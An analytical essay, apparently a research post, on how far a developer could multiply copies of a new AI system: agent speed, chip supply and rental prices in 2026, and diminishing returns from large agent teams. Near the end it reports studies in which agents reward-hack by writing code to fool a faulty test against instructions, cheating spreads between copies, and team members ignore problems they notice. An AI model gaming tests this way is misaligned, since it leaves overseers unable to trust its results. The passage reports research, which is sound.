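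The value of speed can also depend on events outside the computer. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages, when they have to read logs and find the cause while every minute costs money. Ten agents might check ten possible causes at once, unless each check depends on the result of the last.

### What a fast copy waits for

Harris describes an agent's usual loop as writing code, using a tool, checking the result and deciding what to do next. Faster chips for running the model shorten only part of this loop.

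Suppose one round of the loop takes 30 seconds. The model spends 2 seconds reading the latest results and 16 seconds writing 800 tokens, and then the tests run for 12 seconds. At eight times the writing speed, the writing takes 2 seconds and the round takes 16. The agent is 1.9 times as fast, at six times the price per token. If writing took no time, the round would still take 14 seconds. The reading time stays at 2 seconds because these services mainly speed up writing. Anthropic says its fast mode raises output speed but isn't aimed at reducing the delay before the first token.

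OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds within a working day. That is plausible where the delay came from analysing results and planning what to try next. But a six-hour training run still takes six hours when a faster copy orders it, unless the company gives the run more chips.

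People are slower still. In an outage, OpenAI's engineers are responsible for judgement and for deploying the fix. An agent may have a repair ready in two minutes and then wait twenty for someone to read and approve it. Removing the human check would speed up repairs more than any new chip could, but it would also remove the person who might notice that a repair is wrong.

The chips can stay busy when a copy pauses for a test, because the operator can move the copy's record to cheaper storage and give its place in the batch to another copy. OpenAI charges $0.40 to reuse a million stored input tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $8 to process them from scratch, which suggests that keeping a record is much cheaper than rebuilding it. If the fast copies in Dean's example spent half their time waiting, about 2,000 of them could take turns in the 1,000 places. Each would finish its work more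 slowly than its writing speed suggests.

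## How fast and at what price more computers can be had

A developer that wants to run more copies than its own computers can hold must get chips from somebody else. In the formula (k − 1) × c, the hardware for each extra copy has a fixed price. Bostrom thought computing power would grow in proportion to spending only in the short term, and he described two later stages in which it wouldn't.

In the slightly longer term, digital minds occupy a growing share of the world's computers, and investors bid up the price of running another copy until it roughly equals the income that copy earns. Suppose a copy needs one chip and does work worth $50 an hour. A company that rents the chip for $6 an hour makes $44 an hour, so it and its competitors look for more chips. While the number of chips is fixed, the rent rises to nearly $50. Most of the gain then goes to whoever owns chips or rented them earlier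 at the old price.

If the rent for a chip rises from $6 to $50 an hour, $1 billion rents about 2,300 chips for a year instead of about 19,000. The rent would probably settle somewhere in between, because the most valuable jobs are done first and each additional copy of the system earns less than the one before.

The rent also roughly indicates what the least valuable work done on chips is worth. If employers wanted unlimited amounts of expert work at a programmer's wage, a chip would earn $100 to $200 an hour at Milkweed's rate of two hours of that work for each hour on an H100, and nobody would rent it out for $6. Evidently employers want only a limited amount at that wage, or people spend so much time setting and checking the work that the chip earns far less.

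Bostrom allows that a project may pay less for chips if it alone has mastered the technology, because no rivals would be bidding for chips to run digital minds. It would still have to pay chip owners at least what their existing customers pay, and that price would rise as it sought more chips and had to displace more valuable work. This advantage seems unlikely to last long today, because several developers of similar size are competing for the same chips.

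In the last stage, high prices lead manufacturers to make more chips in existing factories and to build new ones, which takes years unless a superintelligence is already running the manufacturing.

### How much one developer could take

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a seventeenfold increase in two years. The estimates for other developers are less certain.

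| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

By then manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Cloud companies need time to install chips after they arrive, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of those.

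So if OpenAI had outbid everyone else for every running chip in the world, it would have had only seven to ten times as many as before, which is at most one order of magnitude and well short of the several that Bostrom suggested. A developer can multiply a new system by more than this only if it starts by running it on a small part of its own chips. The leading company in AI 2027, which assigns 6% of its computing to automated researchers, could run about 17 times as many of them by giving them all its chips, and 110 to 170 times as many by also taking all of everyone else's.

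Those other chips are already in use. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's running chips. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but they used a large part of their share for other things. Google gives about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, and both companies use many chips to choose the advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI thinks larger recommendation systems could easily bring Meta tens of billions of dollars a year in extra revenue, so Meta wouldn't give up those chips cheaply. Other companies use chips to run open-weight models, to generate images and video, or for biology or robotics.

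Rental contracts also make chips slow to change hands. Most of the rental market uses contracts of at least six months, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 article by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. AI laboratories sign for four or five years and rent blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A cloud company can't rent those chips to a higher bidder until the contract ends, unless the tenant agrees to leave.

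A developer can sometimes rent capacity from a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, now part of SpaceX. The deal also included part of a second site and cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. This is probably the clearest recent case of a developer expanding quickly with money alone, and it was possible because another developer was willing to give up a large working site.

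Opportunities of this kind will become rarer if the leaders keep growing faster than everyone else. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two largest developers begin with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. For them to keep up that pace afterward, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

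### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In 2025 most people in the business had expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

Buyers couldn't always get more chips by paying more. On-demand rentals, which a customer can start at any time without a contract, had sold out for every type of chip. Even 64 older chips were hard to find, because half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September.

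Published prices hid much of this. Cloud companies usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only occasionally, so in a shortage their data centres fill up before prices rise. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average H100 price of $2.82 in January 2026 and $2.80 in March, in a table that also marks on-demand rentals as sold out from February.

The AI companies' customers noticed the shortage too. Anthropic's service for programmers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. That is almost 23 hours of outages, compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99% that large cloud companies usually manage. Anthropic began counting usage more strictly between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, and OpenAI set daily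 limits to discourage very long sessions, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

OpenAI also announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to use the chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for computing capacity that OpenAI could use soon. Customers who build software on OpenAI's models were using 15 billion tokens a minute by the end of March, up from 6 billion in October.

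Smaller buyers had less room to negotiate. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. In India, rents rose by 20% to 70% within a year, and growing start-ups also had to accept three-year contracts, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

The developers have a strong reason not to keep spare chips for surges like this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was better to lose some customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. A laboratory that buys this way will have few unused chips when a much better system first works, though it can still reassign chips from its other projects, as OpenAI did with Sora's.

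### Memory, power and buildings

Higher prices should eventually bring more chips, as Bostrom expected, but at first they can reduce supply. In early 2026 the contract prices of common kinds of computer memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Manufacturers raised AI server prices by more than their own costs had risen. SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new data centres because they no longer expected to make enough money from them, which made the rental shortage worse.

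Memory will probably remain scarce for some time. Three companies, including Samsung and Micron, make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory for AI chips competes for the same silicon wafers. A Samsung executive said that high-bandwidth memory could take up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Micron has already sold more than three quarters of what it will deliver in its 2027 financial year, according to *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

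A chip also needs a building and electricity. The head of Vultr, a cloud company, said in April that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, slow permits and local opposition among the causes of delay. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for an Oracle data centre, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself in case it had to delay or cancel the project. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies may complete only half of their planned data-centre capacity in the near term, so some buyers could have chips they cannot use.

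Some parts of production can grow quickly. Memory companies expanded their high-bandwidth lines about 2.5-fold in 2024, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did the same for advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. Both had existing factories and equipment to build on. Power stations and grid connections usually take longer, and paying more for chips doesn't speed them up.

Manufacturers also have to guess how much of the demand is real. Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment. In November Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, although supply still lagged behind demand. A chipmaker that believes this will be slower to build its next factory.

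### Prices at the end of 2026

Rents rose well beyond their spring level and then began to fall for some buyers. The prices below come from different sellers and types of contract, so they show the direction of change better than its size. Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200, includes the B300 and GB300.

| Date | Chip and type of rental | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
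| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| About February 2026 | Blackwell, short-term | $2.75 |
| April 2026 | Blackwell, short-term | $4.08 |
| October 2026 | H100, reserved from Amazon | $5.97 |
| November 2026 | Blackwell, smaller clusters from SpaceX, before a price cut | $15 to $15.50 |
| November 2026 | The same, after the cut | $10 to $12 |

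The SpaceX figures come from SemiAnalysis research reported in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic had decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the recent market price of $6.53. Around the same time, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, described "a sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in its ordinary commercial sense.

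SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% during November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, where fast connections between chips matter less, and rising significantly for large, well-connected blocks. He added that he "desperately" wanted to rent more chips to run SpaceX's Grok models, but only GB300s that were already online, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. SpaceX rents out chips itself, so Musk has an interest in high prices for large blocks. But the split he describes makes sense, because many sellers can supply a few hundred chips and few can supply tens of thousands in one place.

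### Two orders for chips

Small and very large orders differ in more than price. Suppose a company places a small order, for 1,000 copies of Kimi K2.6. The model's 500 gigabytes of weights fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of fast memory in total. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) lists Amazon's October 2026 price for such a server as $47.757 an hour, paid in advance.

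Copies on the same server can share one set of weights. The 140 gigabytes left on each server can hold the records of about 30 copies that have each processed 128,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies would need 34 servers, at about $1,600 an hour, or $273,000 a week. At the efficiency Epoch AI measured on newer chips, each copy would write about 13 tokens a second, or nearly 40 with speculative decoding. Giving each copy its own server would take 8,000 chips and cost about $48,000 an hour, or $8 million a week.

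The 34 servers have 272 chips, far too few to affect the market price. In December 2026 the company could probably rent them within days, and copying the weights to each server over a fast connection takes only minutes. In March the search alone might have taken weeks, and the company might have had to wait until the autumn for new machines. If it insisted on 1,000 separate servers, it could split the order among many cloud companies, since the servers don't need to communicate with each other. It could also rent some of SpaceX's H200s, but only from early 2027. I would allow a few weeks to three months for an order of that size.

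For the very large order, suppose OpenAI wanted to double the fleet it had at the end of 2025 by adding 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Renting them at Amazon's price would cost about $89 billion a year. At the $2.35 an hour that one-year contracts cost in March, it would cost about $35 billion, but nobody could have rented that many at that price. OpenAI's whole computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's fleet to grow about fourfold again during 2026, and doubling the larger fleet would cost about four times as much.

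The order would also change the market, because it would take 12% to 17% of all the running chips that OpenAI wasn't already using, equivalent to nearly six sites the size of Colossus 1. Few owners have a site that large to spare, and most of the others have tenants with years left on their contracts.

OpenAI's fleet has doubled about every six months since 2023, but it grew through contracts signed well in advance. A developer that started looking for chips only after its new system worked would have to wait for unbooked capacity, and in the spring of 2026 the wait for the first new chips was about six months. Such a developer would therefore probably need a year or more to double its fleet, unless several large competitors agreed to give up their chips.

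### A forecast of supply

Chipmakers seem to have produced at least as many chips as people expected, despite the shortage. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 predates these events.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| The same by the end of 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million |
| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | close to $1 trillion |
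| Leading company's average computing in 2025 | 1 million | about 1 million |
| Leading company's spending on computing in 2026 | $30 to $40 billion | about $50 billion |

The later estimate for the end of 2026 assumes that the world's stock of chips grows two- to threefold during the year, as Epoch AI expected in May. Dean's forecast of the number of chips was good, if anything a little low, but his forecast of spending was less accurate. He expected each H100-equivalent to get cheaper, and his figures imply about $24,000 of spending for each one produced in 2026, while the later figures imply $25,000 to $50,000. The comparison is rough because some of the money pays for buildings and for chips that will arrive in 2027, but higher prices probably explain part of the difference.

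He correctly expected memory to be one of the main limits. But he thought a shortage of wafers was very unlikely before 2028, because AI used only a small part of TSMC's most advanced production. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis was reporting that supplies of both memory and TSMC's advanced wafers were tight.

The shortage came mainly from demand. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people used was growing about tenfold. Smaller and more efficient models can close part of that gap. The estimate of demand is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that process those tokens are.

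A forecast of chip supply can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many chips the developer of a new system could get. Forty million chips in the world don't help a laboratory much if other buyers are willing to pay for all of them.

### Idle chips and busy ones

Between 4 million and 8 million of the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. A developer couldn't have put copies on them right away, because they hadn't been installed and some may have lacked power. The delay has become shorter in some cases. CoreWeave needed about three months to get new hardware working in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

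Some installed chips also stand idle between training runs. In December 2026 the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported in *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* that, according to brokers, some AI companies had rented too much computing power and wanted to resell the surplus. One was a well-known start-up with tens of millions of dollars a month in revenue. Published rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, which suggested that chips were poorly distributed more than oversupplied. However, those indexes mostly cover smaller cloud companies, and the newspaper also reported that spending on AI had levelled off. If spending stays flat while factories keep delivering chips, the idle stock could grow a good deal in 2027.

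Nobody has published a count of these idle chips. The brokers' stories and the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX wanted to fill suggest tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands, compared with well over 10 million in use. At 30 copies to a server, 50,000 chips could hold nearly 190,000 copies of a system that needs as little hardware per copy as Kimi K2.6. But the idle chips would add only a few per cent to a leading developer's fleet.

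Nearly all the other hardware would have to come from existing uses. This still counts as an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, but what a developer gives up to divert the hardware depends on whose chips they are. A developer can move its own within days. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and running models for customers, so it could roughly double the chips available for copies by stopping its research, or free the other half by cutting off its customers. To get more chips than its own, it would have to pay other users enough to give up their work, and then wait for their contracts to end or for new data centres to open.

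## Whether more copies get proportionately more done

Ten thousand copies of an AI system may do less than ten thousand times the work of one, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Sandberg remarks in *Why early singularities are softer* that 10,000 people researching for one year probably can't match 1,000 people researching for ten. Counting human-equivalents means assuming that output grows in proportion to the number of copies.

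Extra workers repeat each other's work, and copies of one program probably do so more often than people with different backgrounds. In AI research, experiments also need the same chips as the copies.

### Two formulas for diminishing returns

Amdahl's law describes jobs in which some steps must follow one another. It is the rule behind the earlier example of a program that no number of processors can speed up more than tenfold. If workers can share out a fraction p of a job, N workers finish it

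1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one worker. Suppose a job would take one worker 100 days and p is 95%. Five of those days are steps that must happen in sequence. A thousand workers get through the other 95 days of work in a little over two hours, so they finish the whole job in about 5.1 days, roughly 20 times as fast. A million workers would save only those two hours.

Some models of research instead raise the number of workers to a power below one. Davidson's model of AI progress uses 0.7, so a thousand times the labour gives 1,000^0.7, or about 126, times the effective labour.

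| Workers | Speedup on a job that is 95% shareable | Effective labour with an exponent of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | about 16,000 |

With this exponent, 10,000 people working for one year get about half as much done as 1,000 people working for ten, which quantifies Sandberg's remark. But 0.7 is a modelling assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. A thousand workers would do the work of 32 with an exponent of 0.5, and of about 500 with 0.9.

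Amdahl's law limits the speedup from extra processors because it describes one fixed job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people do with AI, and discusses it alongside Gustafson's law, which holds that extra processors let people take on more problems in the same time. The owner of a million copies could start 10,000 jobs with a hundred copies on each, and every job in the example would run about 17 times as fast as with one copy. The exponent describes something closer to a whole research field, where there is usually another project to start, though the best ones tend to get done first.

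### Better workers and longer hours

The usual reply is that a copy can be a better worker than the person it replaces and doesn't need to rest. This shortens the steps that can't be divided among copies. If the five sequential days in the example are eight-hour working days, a copy working at human speed around the clock finishes them in 40 hours.

Making each copy think better or faster raises effective labour more than adding copies in the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling what each copy can do in an hour doubles effective labour, but doubling the number of copies raises it by only 62%. The owner would need 2.7 times as many copies to match a twofold improvement in each, and 27 times as many to match a tenfold one. This is one reason to run fast copies even when doing so lowers a cluster's total output.

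Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also expect the number of copies to matter a lot. They argue that soon after AI can do every part of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Even if multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand multiplied effective research effort by only 126, that would be a far larger increase than any field of research could achieve by hiring.

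They take seriously another kind of diminishing return, in which researchers find the easy improvements first. To measure it, they compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has had to grow. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, so AI systems improving their own software could keep speeding up. But the human researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, so their record is a less reliable guide to what copies could do with a fixed stock of chips.

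### Small teams with a fixed budget

Researchers have recently begun to measure how performance changes with the number of AI agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They tested nine models and five ways of organising the work, 260 configurations in all, and gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent.

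Teams improved most over a single agent on financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 35% to 63% when one agent coordinated the others. An analyst's question about a merger is easy to divide, since one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings. Teams did worst on Minecraft planning, where success fell from 57% to 17% when the agents worked without communicating. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a team sent one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could have done both almost instantly.

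Across all six sets of tasks, using a team instead of one agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse on tasks where one agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

Each member of a four-agent team had only about a quarter of the steps, so the average shows that dividing a fixed amount of computing among more agents gained nothing overall. In an overhang, by contrast, an owner with spare computers would give every extra copy a full budget. Extra copies might still do worse on planning, because some of the losses there came from splitting work that didn't need splitting.

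*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law by giving teams of one to five agents coding jobs made of twenty subtasks. In the most divisible jobs, 18 subtasks were independent, and in the least divisible, 16 formed chains of dependence. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most on the most divisible jobs and hardly at all on the least divisible, as the law predicts. Even on the most divisible jobs, teams of most models sped up by less than the law's limit, which is about 3.6 times the speed of one agent for five agents that can share 90% of the work.

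When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files or started subtasks before the ones they depended on, and the median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when the experimenters assigned the work. On the serial jobs, teams with assigned work used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent to finish 1.13 times as fast. A laboratory short of chips could have used the extra tokens for another job.

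Part of the extra work in a larger team is communication. A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and about 500,000 for a thousand. A manager reduces this to one link per agent but may struggle to keep track of everyone. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), coding teams under a manager improved when they grew from two engineers to four and got worse at eight, partly because several agents were changing closely related parts of a program. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but the total kept rising with team size, so one agent used the fewest tokens to do a fixed job.

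### Up to a thousand agents

Larger teams have done better on large jobs when each extra agent had its own computing power. In *Agensh*, a Microsoft study (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents had six hours to rebuild a large existing program from scratch without internet access. This kind of job suits large teams because different agents can write different features. The agents had no manager. Each one announced which piece it was taking, wrote and tested it, merged it into a shared copy of the program and chose another.

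On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a document converter of about 104,000 lines, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so the last eightfold increase in agents added only about four percentage points.

The time teams took to reach the same score is more informative than the share of tests they passed, since the remaining tests are probably the hardest. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour checkpoint, 32 agents by the one-hour checkpoint and eight agents by the 90-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, while an exponent of 0.7 would make them seven times as fast. The checkpoints and the comparison are rough, but larger teams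 clearly reached the same score sooner, though they used many more agent-hours to do so.

For some jobs only the best attempt matters, such as finding the fastest version of a piece of code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave up to 100 agents twelve hours on each of 12 such jobs, which included formal proofs and finding ways to attack a web browser. If agents work separately and their scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N scores will be about

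μ + σ × √(2 ln N).

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises it from 3.0 to 4.3, so a hundred times as much computing improves the best result by about 1.3 standard deviations. In the experiments, 50 separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. Raising the average μ improves the best result by the same amount however many attempts there are.

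Ten teams of ten agents that shared notes scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents. On a hard mathematical formalisation, the best team reached 54.8 points out of 100, compared with 19 for the best separate agent. But a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Earlier research had found that large groups tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring others.

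The Microsoft teams kept improving beyond 100 agents, probably because pandoc has many features to build, while a search for the fastest code has a single goal, so agents can end up duplicating each other's work. The models also differed. Wang and colleagues mainly used a small model, and found that a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored high but varied little from run to run, so extra attempts added little. The same may be true of a very capable new system, in which case its owner would gain more by giving the copies different problems.

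### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

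If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century for one agent running without a break. They may not have been 10,000 times as fast as one agent, because many of them may have been repeating each other's failures. OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem, so it is unclear whether 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long or only slightly longer.

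The agents seem to have spent little of their effort on communication. They used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. Each agent sent about three messages an hour.

OpenAI's staff did some of the organising. They asked separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave smoothly. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about a fluid without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and told them that result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them on. During the run they switched the agents to an improved version of the model. Turning the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17 hours and had to wait for the proof.

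At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. This fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even if nine tenths of the agents' work was wasted, OpenAI had an answer to a problem about 90 years old within four days. For a goal this valuable, an owner may care much less about wasted copies than about how long the answer takes.

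### Copies and experiments on the same chips

Proving a mathematical theorem takes little computing beyond running the agents. AI research also requires training and testing models, and copies that propose experiments faster than the chips can run them have to wait.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes such a queue in a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. Early on, agents had reserved every GPU and about five requests were waiting for each one, yet the GPUs were only about 13% busy. Each agent held its GPU while ordinary processors prepared its program, and for another 12 to 15 seconds while the connection started. After engineers moved the preparation outside the reservation, shortened the connection time and made other changes, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many proposals an hour. The engineers think more agents would probably have lengthened the queue, though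 they hadn't tested this by varying the number of agents.

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Suppose that researchers who lost nine tenths of their computing would work about 2.5 times more slowly. A common kind of economic model then gives

research output = C^0.4 × L^0.6,

where C is the computing available for experiments and L is effective labour. The 0.4 comes from the fact that 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If effective labour is the number of copies to the power 0.7, output grows with the number of copies to the power 0.42. A thousand times as many copies, with no extra computing for experiments, would then produce about 18 times the research, instead of 126 times.

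If a laboratory uses a share x of its chips to run copies and the rest for experiments, its output is proportional to x^0.42 × (1 − x)^0.4, which is highest when x is about 51%. Aschenbrenner's choice to set aside half the chips for experiments is therefore about right on these assumptions. Doubling all the laboratory's chips and keeping the same split would raise its output by 77%, while doubling only the copies would raise it by 34%.

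These exponents are guesses, and the formula favours extra copies because it assumes labour can replace experiments without limit. If every idea needs a test that takes a fixed amount of computing, extra copies add nothing once there are enough to keep the chips fully occupied with tests.

Eth and Davidson think that researchers could get around the shortage. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so automated researchers could reduce the computing power each test needs and run more tests on the same chips. They accept that a fixed stock of chips and months-long training runs would slow progress, but think it could still accelerate. Their workaround depends on small experiments being a good guide to what happens in large models.

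There is little direct evidence on research agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. On one of these, an optimisation contest problem, their average best score was 21% higher. On the fourth task, improving how a small language model is trained, the three extra agents brought no gain. That task was the closest of the four to AI research, though one task can't settle the matter.

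*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, proposes a formula for predicting their performance. The predicted score depends on the logarithms of the number of agents and the hours they work, and it levels off towards 100. The formula has diminishing returns built in by design, so a good fit is better evidence of how quickly returns diminish than of whether they do.

In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff. By the formula above, losing 30% of the computing for experiments reduces output by about 13%, and losing 40% of the staff reduces it by about 19%. The researchers therefore seem to think that agents raise their output by roughly 15% to 24%.

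A 24% gain is useful but small compared with how much work the agents do. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, enough to pay for 24 to 48 hours of a software engineer's time. The comparison is rough because running the agents costs OpenAI less than the list price, but a team that hired three to six engineers for each researcher would expect a gain of more than 24%.

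### Faults that copies share or spread

More copies can also produce more bad work. Repeated attempts help only if they fail for different reasons. If a model can't solve one problem in ten because of something it always misunderstands, a million copies will fail on the same problems, and a copy that checks the others' work may miss the mistake too.

Copies can also pick up faults from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. He gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only code written to fool it could pass, and told them not to write such code. About 7% of agents working alone wrote it anyway. Other agents could see their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat,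 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw the rejected code cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

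Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. After seeing one accepted cheat, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A million copies of one model will all share that model's good or bad habits, whereas a large human staff usually includes a few people who object.

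Teams can also do worse than their members would alone because no member takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible, so they had to choose between the two requirements.

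Single agents put more weight on catching the disease. When a team built the program, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with two other strong Claude models. Two weaker Claude models showed little difference. The programmers in a team tended to stay within their own modules. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, and more likely to ignore a problem they noticed or leave it to someone else.

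Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them across the whole system. That takes little work in a team of nine, but someone has to know in advance which requirements matter. A developer that assigned thousands of copies to a new kind of work might not know this, and their output would need more checking than the output of a few copies.

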